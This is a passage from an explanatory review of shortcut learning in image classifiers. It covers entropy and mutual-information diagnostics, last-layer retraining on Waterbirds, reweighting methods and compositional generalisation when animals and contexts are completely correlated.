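A more basic doubt is that both networks may have trained too briefly and slowly to recognise either animals or contexts well. The learning rate was 0.00001, a hundred times lower than for the digit networks, which also started from random weights. Training ran for 25 passes through about 10,000 pictures in batches of 64, or roughly 3,900 steps. The networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures would show whether they were undertrained.

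### Other reasons for low entropy

The unbalanced training set was also less varied than the balanced one. A network trained without pictures of bears in snow, indoors or in the dark may learn fewer features, even if it doesn't use grass to identify bears. Entropy could then fall because the training pictures were more alike, even if the network had learned no shortcut.

A third training set, in which every picture with a common context shows one of the six animals on grass, could separate these explanations. It would fill six cells of the grid, as the unbalanced set does, but the grass wouldn't help predict the label. If entropy fell as much as it did with the six pairs, lack of variety would be enough to explain the drop. If entropy stayed higher, the correlation would be the more likely cause. The training sets would need to be the same size, because a smaller set also means fewer training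 steps in 25 passes. Bansal and colleagues give one approximate total and don't state how many pictures each set contained.

This objection applies less to Colored MNIST, because the handwritten shapes stayed the same and only the colours changed with the strength of the correlation. A complete correlation halves the number of digit-colour combinations, but entropy had already begun to fall at weaker correlations.

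Low entropy can also occur without the network having learned a shortcut. Many networks, including ResNet-18, use ReLU units, which often output exactly zero. A neuron that outputs zero for most pictures has low entropy because most of its activations fall in the same bin, but it may still respond to something as specific as a bear's face.

Exact zeros also affect the estimate of mutual information. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) explains that Kraskov and colleagues designed their method for continuous variables, which almost never repeat a value. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, warns that duplicates can bias nearest-neighbour estimates unless the user handles them, for example by adding a little noise. Bansal and colleagues don't describe such a step.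 If they averaged each activation over the whole picture first, exact zeros would be rarer and the problem smaller.

### Which pictures produced the activations?

The method is appealing in practice because it should work on unlabelled pictures like those in the training set, as Bansal and colleagues emphasise in their summary. For the six animals, however, they used an evaluation set balanced over all the common contexts. If the ten contexts had equal shares, nine pictures in ten showed an animal outside the common context it had in the unbalanced training set.

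The measurement therefore needed no labels, but it used out-of-context pictures. A developer who has such pictures could label a few hundred and test the network directly. The experiment with biographies also used a balanced selection. The shuffled-label experiments are closer to the intended use, because shuffling changed the training labels and left the evaluation examples similar to the training examples.

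This matters because mutual information depends on the pictures as well as the network. Suppose a network has one neuron for grass and another for bears. On pictures where every bear stands on grass and no other animal does, the two neurons rise and fall together, so their mutual information is high. On a balanced set they do so less closely, and their mutual information falls even though the network is the same. Results from balanced pictures therefore may not hold for ordinary ones.

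NICO++ contains everything needed for a better test. An experimenter could run both networks on new pictures from the six matched cells alone and check whether the difference in entropy and mutual information remains. Both networks would process the same ordinary pictures, the only kind available to a developer without out-of-context pictures.

### Why one network's score is hard to interpret

Even if the measures respond to shortcuts, no single entropy value shows that a network has learned one. Bansal and colleagues trained digit networks with one to four layers and found the expected trend at each depth, but the range of values differed between depths, so an entropy that is low for one architecture may be high for another.

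They therefore present the method as a way to compare networks. The user has to know either that one of the networks generalises well or which kind of memorisation to expect. The kind matters because the two kinds shift the measures in opposite directions. If a network follows the context and also memorises a few exceptions, the two effects could partly cancel, and its average entropy might look normal.

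Entropy also varies widely between neurons in a single network, as does mutual information between pairs of neurons. Bansal and colleagues warn that this variation could hide moderate differences, such as a change of 0.5 in the strength of the correlation. Without a balanced network for comparison, a developer can't learn much from the average score of one network trained on one-context animals.

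### Independent evidence

No replication of the six-animal measurements appears to exist. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of memorisation in language models, discusses Bansal and colleagues' distinction but explicitly doesn't test their entropy result.

*Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest independent support. It measures effective rank, the entropy of how a network's variation divides among independent directions. If two neurons always vary together, all their variation lies in one direction and the effective rank is 0. If their variation divides equally between two directions, the effective rank is log 2.

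The networks were trained on either digits with a usual colour for each class or small photographs with a usual type of image corruption for each class. As more training pictures had the usual colour or corruption for their class, the effective rank fell. This held for a simple convolutional network on the digits, a ResNet-18 on the photographs, and vision transformers on both. At a correlation of 99%, the neurons also formed clearer groups with similar activations.

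This experiment includes accuracies, unlike the six-animal experiment. The first column of the table is the baseline, where 10% of pictures match by chance because there are ten classes.

| Share of training pictures that follow the pairing | 10% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy on unbiased test pictures | 99.87% | 88.27% | 68.13% | 36.21% | 13.61% |
| Photographs, accuracy on unbiased test pictures | 78.71% | 46.15% | 34.18% | 26.76% | 20.94% |

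Park and colleagues also tested the link in the other direction by adding a training penalty that made neurons more alike. They used digits with a fairly weak colour correlation of 60%. Accuracy fell from 97.81% to 38.15% on digits with another class's colour, but only from 99.49% to 96.25% on digits with the usual colour. Forcing neurons to share information made the network rely more on colour. This is good evidence that redundancy and shortcuts are connected, although it doesn't show that redundancy always comes from a shortcut.

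Whether the shortcut is visible also depends on the measure. Park and colleagues computed a second summary of the same activations, the normalised nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of all the directions. On the digits it was 2.47 without the correlation and 2.46 at 99.5% correlation, with slightly higher values in between, so a developer using this measure would have missed the shortcut.

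*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) tracks the mutual information between the input picture and the network's internal representation during training. On digits with an artificial shortcut, mutual information rose at first and then dropped sharply. On photographs of celebrities with a natural shortcut, it settled at a lower value than without the shortcut. Bansal and colleagues found high mutual information between neurons, which is consistent with these results because neurons that duplicate one another can together retain less about the picture. This method also relies on comparison with a network trained without the shortcut.

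Some information measures of memorisation use labels. Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023) measure how much information a network's features carry about the true labels in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*. Such a measure can't distinguish the two rules by itself on one-context pictures.

### Finding exceptions, regions and names

Several newer methods look for more specific evidence than an overall lack of variety. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) searches for training pictures that break the shortcut, without context labels. It uses a signal from the trained network, whereas earlier methods of this kind mostly use signals from early in training. Such a search helps when a few bears stand in water and nobody has recorded which, but not when the correlation is complete, because then no training picture breaks the shortcut.

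Another approach is to find which part of an ordinary picture affects the answer. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to a network's output, so a map that highlights the grass beside a bear but not the bear would suggest a context rule. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) computes separate maps for regions that contribute to the shortcut and to the task, then groups pictures with similar patterns to direct human inspectors to the riskiest pictures.

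*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that saliency maps may fail basic sanity checks or change after tiny alterations to the picture. Some of the six contexts would also be hard to locate on a map. Dim light, for example, covers the bird as well as its surroundings, so a highlighted bird could mean that the network had recognised the bird or the dim light.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, describe a method called BEE that gives the shortcut a name and needs no counterexamples. It uses CLIP, which represents pictures and words as lists of numbers in the same space. For the six animals, it would work as follows:

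1. Give the classifier one set of weights per animal, starting from CLIP's representation of the animal's name.
2. Train these weights on the labelled pictures. If every bear stands on grass, the weights for "bear" can drift towards "grass".
3. Use a captioning program to describe the training pictures, extract the concepts it mentions, and remove those that name or describe one of the animals.
4. Score each remaining concept by its similarity to the bear weights, minus its lowest similarity to the weights of any class.

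A concept with a high score is close to "bear" but not to every animal. On Waterbirds, the method picked out concepts such as forest and bamboo for landbirds, and lake, boat and lifeguard for waterbirds.

Păduraru and colleagues tested BEE under complete correlation by removing the counterexamples from Waterbirds. With standard training, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 43.2%. It rose to 57.9% when they made the weights of both classes equally similar to each concept BEE had found, but only to 46.6% when they used randomly chosen concepts. This suggests that the detected concepts were affecting the classifier's answers. On celebrity photographs, also without counterexamples, worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

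On ImageNet, the method linked firemen to the class "fire truck". A version of CLIP trained on ImageNet recognised the bird in every generated picture of a peafowl alone. When firemen stood beside the peafowl, the model recognised the bird in 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet fell from 100% to 30.1% on the same pictures. Concepts found with one model can therefore reveal weaknesses in others trained on the same data.

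BEE can work without counterexamples because it uses information that the six-animal training set lacks. CLIP has already learned what "bear" and "grass" mean from other pictures and text, and the filter in the third step classifies grass as not part of being a bear. This fits Mucsányi and colleagues' argument that solutions to the problem rely on extra information. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights has no connection to words, so BEE can't read a shortcut directly from its weights.

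A developer could still run BEE with CLIP on the six-animal training pictures to find contexts that a classifier trained on them might learn to use. It would probably find grass and water more easily than "dim" or "outdoor", because a caption is more likely to mention a lake than the lighting. The result would be a list of contexts the ResNet-18 might use, and checking whether it does would still require pictures such as a bear in a lake.

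## Does a network that follows the context also learn the animal?

A network that labels a bear in water "dog" may have failed to detect the bear, or it may have detected the bear but given more weight to the water. A network that can't detect bears needs further training, but if it only gives them too little weight, changing its final layer could be enough.

There are therefore three separate questions: whether the network's features contain information about the animal, whether the final layer uses that information, and whether the prediction stays correct when the context changes. In the worked example with bears and dogs, the animal signal was present and had a positive weight, but the model still classified every bear in water as a dog.

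### Refitting the final layer

The layers before the last one turn each picture into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. Researchers call these numbers features too. The final layer multiplies them by weights and adds them up to give each class a score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose replacing only these final weights, a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

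1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training pictures with standard training.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take labelled pictures that include every combination of class and context. Keep all the pictures of the rarest combination and an equal number of each of the others.
4. Run these pictures through the frozen layers, and rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
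5. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets many of them to exactly zero.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced selections and average the weights.

In the Waterbirds validation set, the rarest combinations have 133 pictures each, so every fit uses 532 pictures to set the weights of 2,048 features. With so few pictures, removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy after refitting from 92.9% to 87.7%.

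The worked example shows why balanced pictures remove the context from the prediction. The context signal was 3 or −3 and the animal signal 1 or −1. In a balanced set the two agree in half the pictures and conflict in the other half, so the average error is

½ log(1 + e^−(w_animal + 3w_context)) + ½ log(1 + e^−(w_animal − 3w_context)).

This function is convex and stays the same when the sign of the context weight is reversed, so the best context weight is 0 for any animal weight. The refitted layer then follows the animal. If the features contained no animal signal, it could do no better than chance.

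Accuracy after refitting therefore measures how much information about the animal a weighted sum can extract from the features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) use this measure to compare networks and training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

### What refitting recovers

On the standard version of Waterbirds, which has 240 counterexamples, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The balanced pictures alone could not have taught the network to recognise the birds, because when Kirichenko and colleagues used them to train every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

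How much a network uses the birds is a poor guide to how well its features represent them. In the worst group, the original networks scored from 24.1% to 76.5% across eight combinations of training settings. After refitting, all eight scored between 88.0% and 93.1%.

Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting also nearly eliminates the advantage of Group DRO, a specialised training method introduced by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO minimises the error in whichever combination of class and context has the highest error. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.7%, against 68.9% for standard training. After refitting, Group DRO reached 89.9% and standard training reached 91.1%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from better final-layer weights rather than better features.

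The frozen features also contain information about the background. When Izmailov and colleagues refitted a final layer to predict the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was about 91%. Refitting changes which information the prediction uses without removing the rest from the features.

### Where the bird features come from

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this pretraining and the Waterbirds training separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

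| How the features were trained | Original final layer | Refitted final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds with counterexamples | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without counterexamples | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds with counterexamples, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |

Refitting on features from ImageNet alone reached 88.7% accuracy, and training on Waterbirds with counterexamples raised that by only about four points. Without ImageNet, refitting reached 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a training method teaches good features, especially after pretraining on a large dataset.

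Pretraining matters less when the training set is large. On the celebrity photographs with few blond men, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without pretraining. That training set has over 160,000 pictures, compared with 4,795 in Waterbirds. Bansal and colleagues trained their six-animal networks from random weights on about 10,000 pictures, which is much closer to the size of Waterbirds.

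### When every training picture fits the correlation

The second row of the table shows the result for complete correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the features without the 240 counterexamples, then used those counterexamples to refit the final layer. Only 56 of the 240 showed a waterbird on land, so each fit used 56 pictures per combination. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%, so the features still separated the two kinds of bird, although training on Waterbirds had not required this.

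A test without refitting supports the same conclusion. A network trained under complete correlation scored 38.4% in the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% in its worse class when the experimenters replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The final layer was therefore using the bird, and well enough to determine the answer when the background offered no competing cue. The grey can't have favoured one class by much, since both classes scored at least 94%.

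We would expect this from the worked example if the scores for animal and context simply add together. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, for a network trained on Waterbirds, the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone closely approximated the score for the whole picture.

They also tested the reverse task, identifying the background instead of the bird. Under complete correlation the worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, about as low as for birds, and it rose to 92.7% when they removed the birds. With two classes, any answer that is wrong about the bird in a mismatched picture is right about the background. The low scores on both tasks therefore suggest that the networks had learned both cues, but mostly followed the background in one mismatched combination and the bird in the other.

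Roder and Schweighofer report a result that seems to contradict all this. Last-layer retraining reached 90.7% accuracy in the worst group with counterexamples but only 15.1% without them, less than half the 33.4% that standard training reached. With a vision transformer, retraining reached 87.7% with counterexamples and 20.9% without them.

The low figures may come from a lack of balanced pictures for refitting rather than a lack of learned features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the method requires a small set of pictures that the misleading feature does not affect. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that the method's assumptions fail without counterexamples, but they don't state which pictures they used for refitting in that case. If they used only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, nothing in those pictures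 would have made the new final layer rely on the bird more than the old one did.

Refitting on such pictures could even make the classifier worse. In the worked example, the absolute weights needed for a margin of 1 add up to 0.333 with the context alone and 0.4 with both cues, so a penalty on that sum sets the animal's weight to zero. If Roder and Schweighofer kept the original penalty, this could explain why retraining scored below standard training.

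Their results on dog breeds fit this explanation. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, no training picture breaks the link between pairs of breeds and their settings. Last-layer retraining lowered worst-group accuracy by 1 to 12 points in all three versions. The best evidence is still the 89.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with balanced pictures. They also used a pretrained ResNet-50 and Waterbirds without counterexamples, but the features came from different training runs. Refitting the same frozen features on both kinds of picture would settle the question.

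Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested how many balanced pictures are needed to refit a network's final layer. They trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples, then refitted the layer on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 labelled pictures, with equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. For comparison, they used standard training with the same number of counterexamples added to the training set. Refitting needed substantially fewer added pictures to reach a given worst-group accuracy. They found the same for celebrity photographs in which other pairs of attributes were completely correlated.

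The comparison is slightly unfair to refitting, because only half of its balanced pictures were counterexamples. A likely reason refitting still did better is that 128 counterexamples among more than 4,500 ordinary pictures make up under 3% of the training set, and a large network can memorise them individually. In a balanced set of 128, half the pictures contradict the context, and the frozen features limit how much the network can memorise. But refitting with 128 labels did worse than a method by Lee and colleagues, which trains several final layers to make different predictions and needs only four labels to choose between them.

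### What training itself teaches

All the Waterbirds evidence under complete correlation comes from pretrained networks, so it mainly shows that training on one context per class does not erase the bird features a network has already learned. The evidence is less encouraging on whether a network trained this way from scratch can learn features of the animals.

Kirichenko and colleagues reused the two-part images of Shah and colleagues, which have a zero or one in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on images whose halves were completely correlated. As in the original experiment, the network relied only on the top digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. After refitting, it could distinguish the bottom images well when they were other digits or items of clothing, but not when they were photographs of cars and trucks.

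To measure how much of this the network had learned from the lower images, the experimenters trained a control network only to recognise the zero or one, then refitted its final layer for the lower images.

| Lower half of the picture | Refitted accuracy of a network trained only on the upper digit |
|---|---|
| Sevens and nines | 92.5% |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% |

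The network trained on both halves clearly outperformed the control only on sevens and nines, where it reached 99%. On clothing and vehicles, it did about as well as the control. High accuracy after refitting can therefore come from general-purpose features, such as edge detectors, learned for another task. In the case most like an animal photograph, the network apparently learned very little about the object from training under complete correlation. When 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation, refitting gave almost the same accuracy on the lower image as training on that image alone.

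Another of their experiments, like the six-animal grid, used one context per class and no pretraining. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class its own colour and trained a small convolutional network. Its worst-group accuracy was 0%, and refitting raised it to 77.3%. A network trained on digits with unrelated colours scored 94.5%. Much, but not all, of the information about the digits was therefore present. The experiment had no control like the one for the two-part pictures, and handwritten digits are easy enough that refitting a network trained only on colour might also have produced a fairly high score.

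These results are consistent with gradient starvation, but a network may still learn the object if the context alone isn't enough to classify every picture. A set of celebrity photographs with every blond man removed still contained many dark-haired women, whom a network can tell from blond women only by their hair. Worst-group accuracy was 73.1% with features from ImageNet alone and rose to 89.0% after further training without blond men. The contexts specific to each animal could have a similar effect in the six-animal training set. An experimenter could test this by freezing the ResNet-18 trained on the unbalanced set and refitting its final layer on the balanced one.

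### Which layers carry the shortcut

Last-layer retraining divides the network at only one point, but Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divide it at several in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They compare training on clean pictures, where context and class are unrelated, with training on skewed pictures, where they are correlated. They train some layers on clean pictures and others on skewed ones, then use the error on clean test pictures to measure what each group of layers contributes.

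Suppose the division is between the feature layers and the final layer, with these made-up errors:

| Feature layers trained on | Final layer trained on | Error on clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | Clean pictures | 10% |
| Skewed pictures | Clean pictures | 20% |
| Clean pictures | Skewed pictures | 35% |
| Skewed pictures | Skewed pictures | 50% |

The skew adds 40 points of error in total. Skewed features add 10 points even with a clean final layer, because some information about the animal is missing or hard to extract. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this core feature forgetting. With a skewed final layer, replacing clean features with skewed ones raises the error from 35% to 50%. They call this 15-point increase spurious feature encoding, because the skewed features make the context easier for the final layer to use.

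In the real experiments, the researchers divided each network into six blocks. They trained the mixed network alongside an unmixed one, with matching batches and the same settings, so that neighbouring blocks could adapt to each other throughout training. Last-layer retraining, by contrast, starts after the network has learned its features. They tested four architectures, including ResNet-18, on Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and small photographs with a digit blended into one corner.

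No single block explained the whole loss of accuracy. Early blocks contributed mostly to encoding the context, and later blocks mostly to forgetting the object. The blocks also interacted. On the photographs with digits, the separate contributions to encoding usually added up to more than 100% of the loss, while those to forgetting added up to less.

This qualifies Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that the problem lies in the weights on the features, not the features themselves. If later blocks discard information about the animal, a new final layer cannot restore it. Where pretrained networks encoded the context also varied widely. The data set and architecture explained 87% of this variation, so a repair that targets particular layers may work for one network and fail for another. The experiments did not include complete correlation, since the skew held in either 15 of every 16 pictures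 or 127 of every 128.

### When context should count

Refitting lowers accuracy if birds appear on their usual backgrounds as often as in training. Kirichenko and colleagues report that accuracy weighted to match those proportions fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, about tripling the errors. Whether refitting is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier.

Izmailov and colleagues did not want to remove the extra cue in one medical task, detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many of the affected patients already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, and a network can detect the drain instead of the collapse. But to their knowledge no healthy patient in the collection has a drain, so using it need not cause errors on healthy patients. The errors occur on affected patients without a drain, and Izmailov and colleagues aimed to reduce them while still letting the network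 use the drain.

People also rely on context. A blurred white shape on an office desk is easy to recognise as a keyboard, though it might be unrecognisable on its own. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, argue that a good recogniser should ignore an unusual background when the object is clear and use a familiar one when the object is not. (This is a different Bansal from the one behind the six-animal experiment.)

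Researchers trained 340 networks on objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes. They then tested each network on clear objects with random backgrounds, and on objects obscured by blur, fog or other distortions with their usual backgrounds. Networks that did better on one test usually did worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Methods designed to make networks ignore the background, including group DRO, raised scores on the random-background test and lowered them on the obscured-object test.

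Part of this trade-off comes from the tests' design. Every obscured object appeared on its usual background, so a network could classify them all correctly using only the background. Still, the result shows that a high score on out-of-context pictures does not make a network better in every setting.

Ying and colleagues propose two hypotheses about how a network could do well on both tests. The factorisation hypothesis holds that the network must represent object and background in orthogonal directions of the feature space, so that changing the background leaves the object's part unchanged. The feature weighting hypothesis holds that the prediction should depend strongly on the object and slightly on the background, so that context acts as a tie-breaker.

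To measure the weighting, they swapped the object or the background and compared how much the network's features changed. Networks with more separate representations and suitable weighting tended to do better on the two tests. Directly altering the separation and the weighting also changed performance, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that both matter. These experiments show that separation helps, but they can't establish the hypothesis's claim that it is necessary, because an untested kind of network might do well without it.

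This example shows how a tie-breaker would work. Suppose that, where the classifier will be used, an animal on grass is four times as likely to be a bear as a dog, and that each animal looks the same wherever it stands. If a clear view favours "dog" by 100 to 1, the grass reduces the odds to 25 to 1 and the answer is still "dog". If a blurred view favours "dog" by only 1.5 to 1, the grass changes the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "bear".

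How much weight the grass should get depends on how often dogs stand on it. The six filled cells contain bears on grass but no dogs on grass, so the estimated odds that an animal on grass is a bear rather than a dog are infinite, and even a clear view of a dog could not outweigh them. The networks of Ying and colleagues could learn a moderate weight because some of their training pictures broke the pairing between class and context. A training set with one context per class has no such pictures, so even a network that represents the animal and the context separately cannot learn from it how much the context should count.

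## What added information makes the network learn the animal?

If every training picture fits both the animal rule and the context rule, the labels can't favour either. A remedy must therefore add information or make the context rule harder to learn. Researchers have tried labelled counterexamples, more contexts for each class, unlabelled pictures of unusual combinations, and marks that show where the animal is.

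### A few counterexamples

Several methods are designed to make better use of the counterexamples in a training set. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest error. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) needs no context labels. It trains a network in the standard way, then refits the final layer with more weight on the pictures on which the network made larger errors. CORAL adds a penalty when the network's features vary differently from one context to another.

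Roder and Schweighofer measured the worst-group accuracy of these methods on Waterbirds, with and without its 240 counterexamples.

| Method | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Standard training with heavier augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |

With counterexamples, Group DRO, AFR and CORAL all did better than standard training. Without them, all three did worse.

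Group DRO and AFR fail because they only change the weights in an average. Group DRO minimises Σ q_g E_g, where E_g is the average error in group g and q_g is the group's weight. A blank cell has no pictures, so it has no term in this sum. The animal rule and the context rule both have zero error in the filled cells, so the sum is zero for both rules whatever the weights. In the worked example with bears and dogs, every picture changes the context weight three times as much as the animal weight, and counting some pictures ten times leaves that ratio unchanged.

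CORAL's penalty discourages features that distinguish the contexts. If every picture with grass shows a bear and every picture with water shows a dog, comparing the two contexts is the same as comparing the two animals, so the penalty discourages features that distinguish the animals just as much.

Heavier augmentation blends pictures, pastes patches of one into another and changes their colours. This makes the training set more varied, but gives the network no information about which part of a picture is the bird.

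Lee and colleagues also tested reweighting on Waterbirds without counterexamples. Group DRO scored 47.1% in the worst group. Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with more weight on the pictures that a first network got wrong, scored 26.5%. Both did better than standard training in the same paper (7.0%) but worse than guessing (50%). Standard training scored so differently in the two papers that methods can only be compared within the same paper. Scores with counterexamples also vary, with AFR's developers reporting 90.4% on Waterbirds, about 12 points more than Roder and Schweighofer measured.

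### Memorising the exceptions

A network may memorise the counterexamples to a shortcut one by one and still use the shortcut for everything else. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* isolates this effect in a model whose inputs have three parts: an animal feature that always fits the label, a context feature that is five times as strong but fits only 90% of the training examples, and random noise that differs for each example.

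Without the noise, the model learns the context first and gets the exceptions wrong. Those errors then push it towards the animal feature until it classifies everything correctly, including new examples. With the noise, the model can recognise each exception by its random values. Its training error then falls to zero, so no errors remain to push it towards the animal feature.

The paper proves both outcomes for linear models trained on very large data sets. When there is enough noise and the context feature is strong enough, the model gets almost every training example right but labels almost every new example by its context. The linear model of Puli and colleagues failed in the same way. The comparison without noise shows that a partial correlation need not do lasting harm if the model cannot memorise. A complete correlation is different because there are no exceptions to make the model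 learn more than the context.

In real photographs, a twig or an unusual pose could act as the noise. The researchers looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds by estimating each picture's self-influence, which is how much training on that picture raises the probability the network gives to its correct label. Pictures of birds on the wrong background had higher self-influence than pictures of birds on the usual one, so the network depended more on having seen those particular pictures.

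The paper's remedy, memorisation-aware training, works in three steps:

1. Train two networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. Let each network predict the labels of the half it hasn't seen. It can't have memorised those pictures, so it will probably label a bear in water "dog".
3. Train a new network on all the pictures, adding the logarithm of these held-out probabilities to its scores during training.

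Suppose there are two classes, 95% of the pictures follow the correlation, and the held-out predictions give 95% probability to the context's usual animal. Before the new network has learned anything, its adjusted predictions equal the held-out ones. They give the wrong label a probability of 5% for a bear on grass and 95% for a bear in water, so the bear in water changes the weights 19 times as much. Pictures that follow the correlation are 19 times as common, so the two groups' total effects are equal in size. These effects cancel on the context weight, as they would in a balanced set, but add up on the animal weight.

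On Waterbirds, memorisation-aware training reached 88.1% accuracy in the worst group without using context labels in training, compared with 72.6% for standard training. Group DRO, which did use those labels, scored 86.5%. But if class and context were completely correlated, the held-out predictions would be right for every kind of picture, and no group would stand out.

### More contexts per class

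He, Shen and Cui introduced NICO, the smaller forerunner of NICO++, in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019). NICO has 19 classes of animals and vehicles, each in nine or ten contexts. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights on pictures of nine kinds of vehicle, using three to seven contexts per class and the same amount of training data each time, and tested it on all the contexts.

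| Training contexts per class | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 40.6% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points. Part of this gain may have come from an easier test, because with seven training contexts, more of the test pictures showed places that had appeared in training.

Another experiment avoided this problem by training on seven contexts and testing on the other three. Accuracy was 37.1% when the seven contexts were equally common and 33.7% when one context had five times as many pictures as each of the others, or about 45% of the class's training pictures. On animals, a network trained with a dominant context scored 43.2% when the same context dominated the test and 37.2% when that context was rare in the test.

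These effects are small, but the experiments were not designed to detect a complete correlation. Many vehicle classes share contexts such as "on beach" and "on snow", so a context seldom identified a class. The network was also weak, classifying only 63.0% of vehicles and 49.6% of animals correctly after training on a random split. He and colleagues also tried reweighting each batch of pictures to make the network's features less correlated, which usually added only a point or two.

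*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested the effect of background variety under complete correlation. Each picture showed a black handwritten digit on a small photograph. Each of the ten digits had its own set of N photographs, so the photograph always revealed the digit. At test time, each set appeared with a different digit than in training.

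When a small convolutional network was trained with only one or two photographs per digit, its answers almost always matched the photograph. It labelled 37.5% of the shuffled pictures correctly when trained with four photographs per digit, 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32. With eight, it still followed the photograph in 26.9% of the test pictures.

Even with 32 photographs per digit, the training labels did not favour the digit rule, but the context rule had become a list of 320 photographs instead of ten. In Marty and colleagues' terms, its description had grown longer while that of the digit rule stayed the same. Networks with more weights kept using the list for longer as photographs were added. With eight photographs per digit, two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%. These results come from networks trained to minimise squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the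 small network scored about 38% instead of 71.3%.

This result doesn't mean that more pictures of bears on grass would help. Hidayat reused exact photographs, and a network had to learn each one separately, but one short rule, "grass means bear", can cover a hundred different meadows. To make the context rule longer, a developer would need pictures of each animal in different kinds of places.

### How many combinations are enough?

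*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies grids in which two properties, such as colour and shape, each take n values. During training, each value appears in k combinations. Training on the six animals, each in one context, corresponds to n = 6 and k = 1.

They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights and tested them on the missing combinations. Adding more pictures of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy, but adding more values and combinations did. With little variety, the networks learned misleading features. With more, they learned features that distinguished the values but combined them in complicated ways. Only with high variety did the features become linearly factored, which means that the features of a picture are the sum of one part for each property:

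u(animal, context) = u_animal + u_context.

Uselis and colleagues prove that with such features, two combinations per value are enough to classify every unseen combination. This works because subtraction can recover the features of the missing combinations. Suppose the training set has bears on grass, bears in water and dogs in water. Subtracting the features of a bear on grass from those of a bear in water gives the change from grass to water. Subtracting this change from the features of a dog in water gives those of a dog on grass, which no training picture shows. If each animal also appeared in the next animal's context, the shared contexts would link all six animals, and 12 filled cells would determine the other 24. With one context per animal, no two filled cells share an animal or a context, so subtraction can't separate the animal's features from the context's.

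The combinations also have to connect all the settings through shared breeds. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, each dog breed appears in two settings. Subtraction can only compare settings that share a breed, so it can compare dirt with jungle and snow with beach, but not settings from different pairs. Standard training reached only about 51% accuracy on the worst breed in the Medium and Hard versions.

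Two contexts per animal might still not be enough for a network trained from random weights, because the proof assumes features that the networks learned only with high variety. The researchers also helped the networks by giving each one labels for both properties and by using the test set to choose when to stop training.

In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) ask what features a network must have if it succeeds. They consider properties with two values each. They require a final layer trained on any permitted selection of combinations to classify all the others correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever selection it was trained on. One kind of permitted selection contains just over half of the combinations. Another contains one starting combination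 and, for each property, one combination that changes only that property. With two animals and two contexts, both kinds contain three of the four combinations, such as bears on grass, bears in water and dogs on grass.

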